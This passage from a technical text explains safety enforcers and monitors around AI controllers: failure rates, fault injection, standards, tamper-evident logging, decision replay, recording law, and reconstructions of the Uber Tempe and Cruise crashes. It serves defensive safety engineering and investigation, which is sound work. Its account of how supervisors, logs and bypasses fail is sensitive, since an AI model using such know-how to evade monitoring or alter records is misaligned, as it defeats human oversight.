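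Nine tenths of that total comes from common causes, so a third identical system would hardly help. Valves of a different make would reduce these shared failures. Testing twice a year would also be enough, because it lowers the total to about 0.00012.

#### Design errors

None of these figures covers design mistakes. A worn valve fails at a random time, so a rate describes it well. But if an engineer enters a trip setpoint of 468 °C instead of 368 °C, the protection and every copy of it will fail in every emergency. Frequent tests won't reveal the error if the technician checks the equipment against the same wrong number. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX did what its designers intended when it pushed the nose down, so a failure rate for its computer would not have predicted the accidents.

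IEC 61508 therefore also sets rules for the development process that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. They include independent reviews, restrictions on programming and thorough tests. The standard recommends formal methods such as proof, most strongly at level 4. Following the rules makes design errors less likely, but nobody can estimate a failure probability from the quality of the process with much confidence.

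### Injecting faults and measuring delays

Engineers can check many of these assumptions by deliberately causing faults. They cut a sensor's wire, freeze its reading, delay a message or flip a bit in memory, and see whether the enforcer still brings the machine to its safe state. They also use the results to estimate the rate of undetected dangerous failures. If a device has ten dangerous failures per million hours and its self-tests detect 90% of them, one per million hours remains undetected, as in the calculation above. If the self-tests detect all of 300 injected faults, we can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of faults, as long as the injected faults resemble real ones.

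Combinations of faults are harder to cover. A list of 1,000 faults contains 499,500 pairs, and the timing within each pair can vary. On Qantas flight 72, the dangerous pattern was two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A test that varied the gap from 0.1 to 5 seconds in 0.1-second steps would have needed only 50 runs and might have found it, but someone would first have had to think of testing pairs of spikes.

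A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control computer to a simulator that imitates the rest of the machine. Engineers can then try a brake failure at full speed without risking a vehicle. Airbus used such a setup when it investigated the JetBlue incident. However, the simulator can contain the same mistakes as the design. If it also models the brakes as always delivering 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle will stop safely in every simulated test and still crash on a wet road.

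Response time needs to be measured separately, and the worst case matters more than the average. Suppose the vehicle's enforcer runs every 100 milliseconds, takes 20 milliseconds to calculate, and sends its command to brakes that take 80 milliseconds to respond. If a hazard appears just after a check, the total delay is 200 milliseconds. The average wait for the next check is 50 milliseconds, so the average delay is 150. At 6 metres per second, a designer who used the average would place the last braking point 4.5 metres from the obstacle instead of 4.8. In the worst case, the vehicle would then hit the obstacle at 1.7 metres per second.

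Testing may not reveal the longest possible delay. If all of 10,000 measured cycles finish on time, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than three in 10,000 are late. At ten cycles a second, that could still mean one late cycle about every six minutes. For simple code, engineers can calculate an upper bound from the program and the processor, as the Bosch team did for its motor filter. They can also add a watchdog, a separate timer that stops the machine if the enforcer misses a deadline.

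### What the standards ask of a supervisor

Several standards now deal with enforcers around AI, which they often call supervisors or monitors. Hess and colleagues compare the main ones:

- IEC 61508 (2010) applies to electronic safety systems in general. The enforcer needs an integrity level that matches the risk it has to reduce. The standard advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above.
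- ISO 21448 (2022), the road-vehicle standard on inadequate functions, requires the vehicle to detect when it is approaching or leaving its operational design domain, and then to carry out a controlled fallback. Developers have to look for unknown dangerous situations as well as test the known ones.
- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds a framework for AI in road vehicles to ISO 21448 and to ISO 26262, the standard on faults. The developer has to build a documented argument that the AI component is safe enough in its place in the vehicle, and a monitor outside the component can support that argument.
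- ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance for AI in all industries. It recommends supervision functions that keep an AI system within defined safety limits, and it emphasises formal methods.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. An enforcer that compares a distance with v²/10 is ordinary software, so the existing standards apply to it even if the primary controller is in class III. TR 5469 contains only advice, but ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

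These standards give developers good reasons to use an enforcer but less help proving that a particular one is adequate. Hess and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not analyse how specific kinds of safety filter contribute to functional safety. ASTM F3269, the drone standard described earlier, is more specific about the parts of an enforcer.

### Does an enforcer reduce the work of certification?

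Hobbs and colleagues argue that an enforcer is usually simpler to verify than the primary controller because it has to keep the machine safe but doesn't have to perform the task well. Verifying the enforcer does not become harder when the controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the verification when the controller changes. Like the drone standard, they warn against using an enforcer as a substitute for a trustworthy controller.

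Hess and colleagues expect safety filters to reduce testing, because one proof can cover a whole class of similar situations. But they warn that proving that a safe set is invariant can take as much effort as validating the controller itself, depending on the number of state variables and how uncertain the model is. It is not yet known whether filters reduce the total work.

An enforcer can add verification work at first and reduce it later, because the safe set doesn't have to be certified again for each new version of the controller. Suppose validating a controller without an enforcer takes 100 days. Certifying the safe set also takes 100 days, and testing a controller that runs behind the enforcer takes 20. The first version then takes 120 days with the enforcer and 100 without, but five versions take a total of 200 days with it and 500 without. The saving depends on the safe set staying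 valid, and new brakes or a heavier load would require a new proof.

The number of state variables matters at least as much. The proof for the braking vehicle fits on half a page, but the grid methods described earlier can't handle a drone with 12 state variables. According to Hess and colleagues, finding the largest safe set requires especially heavy computation. A designer can certify a smaller set with less work, but the enforcer will then intervene more often.

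The case for an enforcer is therefore strongest for a machine with simple dynamics and a controller that changes often, such as a warehouse robot that receives new software every month. The case is weaker if the same network chooses the action and measures the distance to an obstacle, because retraining the network also changes the enforcer's input, and the developer has to collect the evidence for that input again.

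## What must be recorded

If the vehicle in the running example hits the obstacle even though its enforcer passed every test, the cause may have been a slippery road, a wrong distance reading, an error in the program, or someone switching the enforcer off. The damage looks the same in each case, so investigators can tell these causes apart only if the vehicle recorded the right data at the time.

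### From an investigator's questions to a record

The record must contain what an investigator will need to know. The table shows one record from a wet day. The vehicle is approaching the obstacle at 6 metres per second, and the enforcer checks ten times a second whether the vehicle could still stop in time from its next predicted position.

| Question | Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Time and sequence number | 14:32:07.700 UTC, error below 1 ms; record 48,213 |
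| What did the sensors measure? | Sensed state | Distance 3.8 m, speed 6.0 m/s; sensors healthy |
| What did the primary controller propose? | Proposed action | No braking |
| What did the enforcer command? | Command | Braking at 5 m/s² |
| What did the vehicle do? | Action carried out | Slowed at 3 m/s² |
| Which limit applied, and how close was it? | Active constraint and margin | d ≥ v²/10; margin +0.2 m now, −0.4 m at the next check |
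| Why did the enforcer intervene? | Reason | Predicted margin below zero |
| Did a person intervene or disable anything? | Operator inputs and bypasses | None |
| What was running? | Versions | Controller 4.2, network 31, enforcer 1.7, limits 12 |

According to this record, the enforcer worked as designed. By the next check the vehicle would have been too close to stop, so the enforcer commanded full braking. But the wet road allowed a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, and the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 3.6 metres per second. If the log had held only the command, an investigator would have calculated that the vehicle stopped in time. The recorder can measure the response only after the command, so it fills in the response field one cycle later.

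The record should also include each sensor's reading and the value the computer chose. In the earlier example of three angle-of-attack sensors, a log of the median alone would not show that one was faulty.

Checks that pass need a record too. If a log contains only interventions, an empty log could mean that the vehicle drove safely all day or that someone had switched the enforcer off.

Version numbers are useful only if the manufacturer keeps the matching programs, network weights and limits. In the earlier example of the mistyped reactor setpoint, investigators would see from the log that the protection system did not act at 400 °C, but they would need the file of limits to find out why. A fingerprint calculated from the file's contents identifies it more reliably than a version number, because two different files can be given the same number by mistake.

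### Recording continuously or around an event

A 200-byte record holds 25 eight-byte numbers. At 100 records a second, a machine produces 20,000 bytes a second, or 72 MB an hour. If it ran continuously for a year, it would produce about 631 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk.

Video takes up far more space than the enforcer's numbers. One camera, compressed to 5 megabits a second, adds 2.25 GB an hour. Six cameras recording continuously add 13.5 GB an hour, or about 118 TB a year. A designer can therefore usually record the enforcer's numbers all the time, but may keep video only around important events.

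An event can come without warning, so a recorder keeps the last few seconds of data in a pre-trigger buffer, a block of temporary memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. When a trigger occurs, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent memory and keeps recording for a few more seconds. Twenty seconds of the numbers above take up 400 kB, while fourteen seconds of video from six cameras take up about 53 MB.

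Event data recorders in cars store data when an event triggers them. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road safety agency, defines an event as a physical occurrence that reaches a set threshold, or the firing of a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag. The usual threshold is a change in speed of 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 36 kilometres per hour slows by only about 1.7 kilometres per hour, so if no airbag fires, the recorder may store nothing even when the collision is fatal.

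A trigger can also be so sensitive that newer events overwrite a crash record. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles*, OICA and CLEPA (2026), which represent vehicle makers and European suppliers, call three triggers for lorries and buses unreliable signs of a crash: sudden deceleration, the activation of a safety system, and the vehicle's last stop. They consider sudden deceleration too sensitive for data that the vehicle must keep for months. If a bus has room for ten events and brakes hard five times a day, it overwrites a crash record after two days.

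The industry groups would rather trigger recording by detecting a collision. This protects crash records but misses the near-collisions where an enforcer prevented an accident, which are the best evidence of how well the enforcer works. A designer can also trigger recording at each intervention and store those records separately, so that they never overwrite crash records.

Frequent triggers also wear out permanent memory. Suppose a bus makes 300 long stops a day and writes each one to memory cells that last for 100,000 writes. The cells would wear out in about 11 months. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises an amendment that addresses this wear by letting the recorder hold some data in temporary memory until another trigger occurs or someone turns off the vehicle's main switch.

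### How often to take a reading

The US rule for event data recorders in cars used to require readings twice a second for the 5 seconds before a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended this to ten readings a second for 20 seconds, which raises the number of readings of each quantity from about 10 to about 200. The agency's research had found that 5 seconds often left out critical manoeuvres before crashes at intersections and crashes in which a car left the road.

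The recording rate matters as much as the length of the recording. In the earlier example of chattering, the brakes went on six times in a second and a half, or once every quarter of a second if the applications were evenly spaced. A recorder that takes a reading every half second would catch the brakes at the same point of the cycle each time, so the log would show them as always on or always off. To show an oscillation at all, a recorder needs more than two readings per cycle, which here means more than eight a second.

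International rules are moving in the same direction. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2026 proposal to record yaw rate, the speed at which a car turns about its vertical axis, ten times a second instead of twice. A car can start to skid and swing back between two readings half a second apart.

A recorder that samples at a fixed rate can miss a switch between controllers. For the enforcer, the recorder can avoid this problem by logging the exact time of every switch, which takes little space because switches are rare.

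### Clocks that agree

The sensors, the enforcer and the brakes may each have their own computer and clock. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts in a million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Suppose the brake computer's clock is 200 milliseconds behind the enforcer's, and the brakes respond 80 milliseconds after a command. The log would show the brakes responding 120 milliseconds before the enforcer gave the command.

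Computers correct their clocks by exchanging messages. In this example, the brake computer compares its clock with a reference clock:

1. The reference sends a message at 0 milliseconds on its own clock.
2. The brake computer receives it at 32 milliseconds on its clock.
3. The brake computer replies at 40 milliseconds on its clock.
4. The reference receives the reply at 12 milliseconds on its clock.

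The message appears to take 32 milliseconds one way and −28 the other. Half the difference is (32 + 28) / 2 = 30, so the brake computer's clock is 30 milliseconds fast. Half the sum is 2, so the real travel time is 2 milliseconds. The calculation assumes that both messages take equally long. If the reply had taken 6 milliseconds instead of 2, the calculated clock error would have been 28 milliseconds, which is 2 too low.

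Correcting a clock can make it jump, so two records may have the same time or appear in the wrong order. A sequence number that only increases preserves the order. Each timestamp should give the time of measurement. If the recorder adds it when the data arrives, a network delay looks like a delay in the machine.

### Surviving the crash

A crash can cut the vehicle's power while the last seconds are still in temporary memory, which loses its contents without electricity. Capacitors, which store a small electric charge, have to keep the recorder running until it has copied the data. The usable energy is

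E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²)

where C is the capacitance, V₁ the voltage at the start and V₂ the lowest voltage at which the recorder still works. A recorder that draws 2 watts and needs half a second to write its data uses 1 joule. If the voltage may fall from 25 to 10 volts, the capacitor needs about 3.8 millifarads. Doubling the writing time doubles the required capacitance.

The dispute over the longer US recording window was partly about the capacitors that supply backup power. MEMA, an association of suppliers, told NHTSA that larger capacitors could change the circuit board's layout, the housing and the space the unit needs in the car. Some manufacturers might then have to repeat crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that over 99% of vehicles already have recorders and that the change needs little extra memory. They are right about the memory, since even 200 readings of 20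 two-byte quantities take only 8 kB, but this does not address the suppliers' concern about backup power.

NHTSA postponed the September 2027 deadline for the longer window. The requirement will now apply to 25% of a manufacturer's vehicles with recorders from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers and for vehicles built in stages.

The memory also has to survive the impact. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R169* (2026) summarises a 2026 proposal on recorders for heavy vehicles that gives manufacturers two ways to show this. They can rely on where they mount the recorder and how much shock it withstands, or demonstrate that it survives an impact of a given severity, with reference to the UN's crash-test rules for cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working group had not decided as of March 2026 whether to require fire-resistant storage.

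Aircraft recorders are much tougher. Their memory must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, a fire of 1,100 °C for an hour and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. A machine that cannot carry such a device can send a short summary of each intervention to another computer by radio, though only while it has a connection.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

A manufacturer, an owner or an intruder may have a reason to alter a log after an accident. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and each new fingerprint in the chain depends on the new record and on the previous fingerprint:

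hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

A toy function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new record, and takes the remainder after division by 97. The records are three distances in centimetres, and the starting fingerprint is 0:

| Record | Fingerprint | If someone changes 440 to 540 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 15 |
| 440 | 60 | 63 |
| 380 | 24 | 45 |

The last fingerprint changes even though the last record is the same. In this toy version, anyone could find another set of distances that gives 24, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

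Someone who controls the recorder can still change a record and recalculate every later fingerprint in the chain. The recorder therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone else, such as an insurer or a regulator, who cannot alter the log. If it does this once a minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of records without being noticed. The outside copy also shows whether someone has cut off the end of the log.

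A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, so storing one per record adds about 11.5 MB an hour at 100 records a second. Storing one per second adds only 115 kB an hour. The fingerprints show whether anyone changed the data after the recorder stored it, but a chain that includes a false sensor reading is still valid.

A hash chain also does not stop anyone from reading or deleting data. A group from the engineering association IEEE warned in its comments on the US rule that unauthorised people could reach a car's data through its diagnostic port after a crash. It asked NHTSA to require digital keys that lock the data but give access to the owner and others with a legal right to it.

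### When a decision can be replayed

To replay a decision, investigators run the same program on the same inputs and check that it produces the same output. They can then change one input and see what the system would have done. For example, they could test whether the vehicle would have braked in time if the enforcer had been set for a wet road.

Replaying the vehicle's enforcer is easy because its decision depends only on the distance, the speed, the proposed action and the limits, all of which are in the sample record. If the enforcer latches, investigators also need to know whether the backup controller was already in control.

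A neural network is harder to replay exactly. Investigators need:

- The exact weights and program, and the same type of processor
- The original images, since compression changes the pixels
- Anything the network remembers from earlier images
- The starting value of any random number generator
- The order in which data arrived from different sensors

Even then the result can differ slightly, because computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The difference rarely matters, but it can change a decision when a score is almost exactly at a threshold. Developers can choose settings that keep the order of the calculations the same, though the calculations usually run slower.

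Storing the original images takes a lot of space. A network that receives ten colour images a second, each only 640 by 480 pixels, takes in about 33 GB of uncompressed data an hour. Keeping only the 20 seconds before each intervention requires 184 MB per intervention, which is manageable if interventions are rare.

If the primary controller is a language model that runs on another company's servers, exact replay is often impossible, because the company may have changed or withdrawn the model and the machine's owner usually never had the weights. The record can then contain only the instruction, the other inputs, the model's name and version, and its answer. If the model explained its choice in writing, that explanation is worth keeping as part of the output, but it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

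An enforcer that receives its data from a network can still be replayed. If the log contains the list of obstacles the network detected, investigators can check whether the enforcer responded correctly to that list. They need the images only to check whether the network missed an obstacle.

### What the law requires

Older recording laws apply to particular kinds of vehicle, while two recent European laws apply to machinery and AI more generally. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already required a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. This new regulation, Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles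 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

| Rule | What the record contains | Period | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flight data recorders | 88 quantities, such as speed, altitude and control positions, on airliners built since August 2002 | Last 25 hours | Cockpit video; most of the computers' internal calculations |
| US car recorders (Part 563) | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 from 2028 | Whether a person or a computer was driving; location; images |
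| UN Regulation 157 (DSSAD) | Times at which the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | Until newer events overwrite the oldest | Speeds, distances and commands |
| UN Regulation 185 | Events in automated driving, plus detailed data after a trigger | Depends on the type of data | Detailed data if nothing sets off the trigger |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Interventions and safety software versions; safety decisions of self-evolving machines | Five years; one year for decisions | Any particular quantity or sampling rate |
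| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | Any particular quantity, for most systems |

#### Aircraft

A typical modern flight data recorder stores 1,024 values of 12 bits each second, so 25 hours take up about 138 MB. The enforcer's log in the earlier example reaches that size in under two hours. Flight recorders sample many quantities at low rates, which works better for recording an aircraft's movements than the inner workings of its software.

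A separate device records cockpit sound. US law forbids the NTSB, which investigates accidents, to publish this recording, although it may publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The NTSB has recommended cockpit cameras, which pilots' unions have opposed on privacy grounds.

#### Road vehicles

Part 563 sets standards for cars that have a recorder but does not require a car to have one. The Driver Privacy Act, a 2015 US law, makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need the owner's consent, a court order or another legal exception, such as a federal safety investigation, to access it.

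The UN's rule on car recorders, Regulation 160, protects privacy by excluding the vehicle identification number, the location, information about the driver, and the date and time from the required data, according to the text published by the European Union. Investigators therefore need other evidence to connect a recording to a particular crash, and without a time they cannot easily match it to traffic camera footage. A proposed supplement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), would widen the exclusion from the driver to "any user", since some vehicles can now be driven by either a person or a computer. The regulation also does not require data from sensors that a car lacks.

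The DSSAD records some of the information these recorders leave out. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that DSSAD data can show whether the automated system was in control during an incident. If it was, in Great Britain the company responsible for the system can be legally liable instead of the person on board. Under Regulation 157, the DSSAD gives times only to the nearest second, so it can show who was driving several seconds before a crash, but not who was driving at the moment of the crash if the driver took over just beforehand.

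Knowing who was in control does not explain why the system acted as it did. TRL describes a second kind of recording, which begins with a trigger and stores detailed data over time. This lets regulators compare what the vehicle did with what it should have done. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's recorder group agreed in April 2026 to require camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. The images could show a pedestrian the network missed, but they also show passers-by who never agreed to be filmed. European data protection law limits how long a company may keep such images and how it may use them.

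#### Machinery

Besides restricting changes to safety settings, the European Union's Machinery Regulation imposes two recording duties from January 2027:

- Every machine it covers must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload.
- A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. This data must remain available for one year after collection.

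The regulation does not list the quantities to record, so a manufacturer could log that a robot stopped without logging its speed or distance from a person. It is also unclear whether the regulation requires recording the decisions of a network that stops learning before the sale, because such a network no longer evolves by itself. A cautious manufacturer would record the network's decisions anyway. At 72 MB an hour, a robot that works 4,000 hours a year produces 288 GB of records.

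The five-year period starts at the upload, so the log entry can expire while the software is still in use. The machine must always be able to identify its installed safety software, which partly makes up for the expired entry. But if a later update replaces that software, investigators may no longer be able to tell from the log when the old version was installed.

By law, manufacturers keep both kinds of data only to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. The regulation does not give an injured worker a right to see the data, although a court may be able to order its release under other laws.

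#### The AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help monitor it after its sale. The law lists specific data only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The manufacturer of an AI-controlled infusion pump would therefore have to decide for itself whether to record the proposed dose as well as the delivered one.

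Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers, usually the manufacturers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

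The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include critical infrastructure such as power grids. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

A model on the market before its compliance date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit lawfully sold before then is enough to exempt later units of the same design. A hospital could therefore buy a new pump in 2030 that has no Article 12 log, unless another law requires one. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

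The same regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope by moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already contained cars, aircraft and trains. Articles 12, 19 and 26 therefore do not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 12 and 19, among others. These requirements need not reflect Article 26, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled robot may have no equivalent duty to keep its logs.

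All these periods can be shorter than a legal dispute. Under EU product liability law, an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim, but the manufacturer may have deleted the decision data six months or a year after the accident. Investigators and injured people therefore need someone to copy the records soon after the event. If a car's recorder keeps only a few events, someone may have to copy them before anyone drives the car again.

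## Reconstructing an incident

When a machine has hurt someone despite its limits, investigators ask whether the fault lay in the limit, the measurement checked against it, its enforcement or the safe state. To find out, they preserve the records, align their timestamps, build a timeline, check it against physical evidence and replay the machine's decisions.

### From separate records to one timeline

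Investigators first make sure that nothing can overwrite the data. They copy the memory and calculate a fingerprint of the copy so that anyone can later confirm that the data is unchanged. They then work only on duplicates. They also need the programs, maps and limits that the machine was using during the incident, because the manufacturer may update them within hours.

The records then need a common clock. An impact is useful because it appears in several of them, for instance as a jolt in the car's log and as a frame of video. If the log puts the impact at 14:32:08.5 and a shop's security camera puts it at 14:30:51.1, the camera is 77.4 seconds behind. A camera that takes ten pictures a second can time the impact only to within a tenth of a second. Comparing the two clocks at a second shared event, such as a traffic light changing, shows whether they also run at different rates.

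Each line of the timeline should give the time, the event and the record it comes from. Measurements, such as "the brakes came on", have to stay separate from conclusions, such as "the car noticed the pedestrian". The timeline should also show where records disagree. In a crash described below, the available figures show another car stopping anywhere from 0.2 seconds before the impact to 0.4 seconds after it. At 18 mph, a car covers almost 5 metres in those 0.6 seconds.

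Physical evidence can confirm or contradict the sensors. In the wet-road example, the vehicle's log gives a speed of 6 metres per second when the brakes came on. Suppose the tyre marks are 3.8 metres long, the damage indicates an impact at 3.6 metres per second, and a test on the same wet road gives a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. The speed at the start of braking was then √(3.6² + 2 × 3 × 3.8), or about 6 metres per second, so the speed sensor was right.

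Investigators can sometimes use physical evidence to answer a question they can't settle from the data alone. After a Tesla crashed in Spring, Texas, in 2021, rescuers found nobody behind the wheel. Fortune (2023) reports that the NTSB concluded from the deformed steering wheel that the driver had been in his seat when the car crashed and had apparently moved to the back afterwards. The street also had no lane lines, which Autopilot needed to work.

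Finally, investigators replay the machine's decisions. If the output matches the log, they probably have the right program and all the inputs. A mismatch could mean an input is missing, someone changed a file, or the computer made an error, such as the flipped bit that Airbus suspects in the A320 incident.

### Finding which part failed

In the wet-road example, the enforcer commanded braking at 5 metres per second squared, but the vehicle slowed at only 3. A worn brake would produce the same two numbers as a slippery road. Recording brake pressure would distinguish the two causes. Full pressure with weak deceleration suggests that the road was slippery and that the limit therefore assumed too much grip, while low pressure suggests that the brakes did not carry out the command.

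| What failed | Fields to compare | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Margin, command, brake pressure, deceleration | Correct readings and full braking on time, but too little room to stop |
| Its measurement | Sensed state, raw sensor data, physical evidence | The log gives 8 m to the obstacle; the video shows 4 m |
| Its enforcement | Predicted margin, command, response, bypasses | Margin below zero, but no command or no response to it |
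| The safe state | Everything after the intervention | The vehicle stopped in time, then a lorry hit it from behind |

A limit can also be too tight, as with the power plants that disconnected too early in the Iberian blackout. Several parts can fail in one incident, so investigators should check all four even after finding a fault.

### Rerunning the event with one change

To find out what would have prevented the harm, investigators change one thing and simulate the event again. In the wet-road example, the vehicle covers 0.6 metres between checks. If the enforcer had acted one or more checks earlier, the results would have been:

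| Braking begins | Earlier by | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 m (actual) | 0 s | 3.6 m/s |
| 4.4 m | 0.1 s | 3.1 m/s |
| 5.0 m | 0.2 s | 2.4 m/s |
| 5.6 m | 0.3 s | 1.5 m/s |
| 6.2 m | 0.4 s | No impact; stops 0.2 m short |

Changing the limit to d ≥ v²/6, which allows for the wet road, would have had the same effect as the last row. The enforcer would have braked at 6.2 metres.

The result depends on the measured deceleration. If the road allowed only 2.8 metres per second squared instead of 3, the vehicle would still have hit the obstacle at 1.1 metres per second after braking from 6.2 metres away. Investigators therefore repeat the simulation over the range of values that the evidence permits.

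Such a simulation can establish whether the vehicle could physically have stopped and how late it could have started braking. It is less reliable for predicting what the sensors would have recorded and how people would have reacted. The recorded images show the scene from the vehicle's actual positions, so if the simulated vehicle brakes earlier, the software needs images that no camera took. A pedestrian might also have reacted differently to a slowing car.

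Rerunning one crash also can't show what problems the change would cause on other days. An enforcer that brakes 0.4 seconds earlier may brake needlessly every morning, so engineers have to test the new limit on recordings of ordinary journeys too.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's log gave the investigators this sequence:

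| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
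| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres away, and from 45 mph it could have stopped in about 29 metres by braking steadily at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum the system was allowed to use. But the designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her movement across the road.

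At 1.2 seconds the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a need to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or to increase braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

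After the delay, the system would brake as hard as permitted only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Because of a small communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact, travelling at 43 mph and already slowing slightly for a turn. If it had immediately braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, it would have hit her at about 31 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes. After the crash, Uber let braking build up faster, at up to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

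The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could have acted as an independent enforcer, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies expected the two sets of radars to interfere with each other, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo chose the variations and assumed ideal sensors, so the result can't be read as an 85% chance of avoiding the crash. In the 17 runs without a collision, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, which depended on her continuing at a constant speed.

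In a different test, described in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash on software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The new software recognised the pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, so the sensor data contained enough information to identify her. The test is weaker evidence about how the new software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber had revised the software after this crash.

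The investigators could check some of Uber's data against Volvo's control modules, which had independently recorded the seconds around the impact. The two sets of figures for the car's motion matched. The operator said she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had registered no input from her for 19 minutes, and a camera showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds.

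The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In the terms of the table above, both measurement and enforcement failed. The software misjudged where the pedestrian was going, and when it finally recognised the danger, the only remaining enforcer was the operator, who was not watching the road.

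### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) later released two reports it had commissioned, one on the technical causes by the engineering firm Exponent and one on its dealings with regulators by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent reconstructed these events from the taxi's data:

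| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane, in view of the taxi's cameras |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

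The taxi moved again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors. After a frontal impact, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error misplaced the lane's edge, so it drove on.

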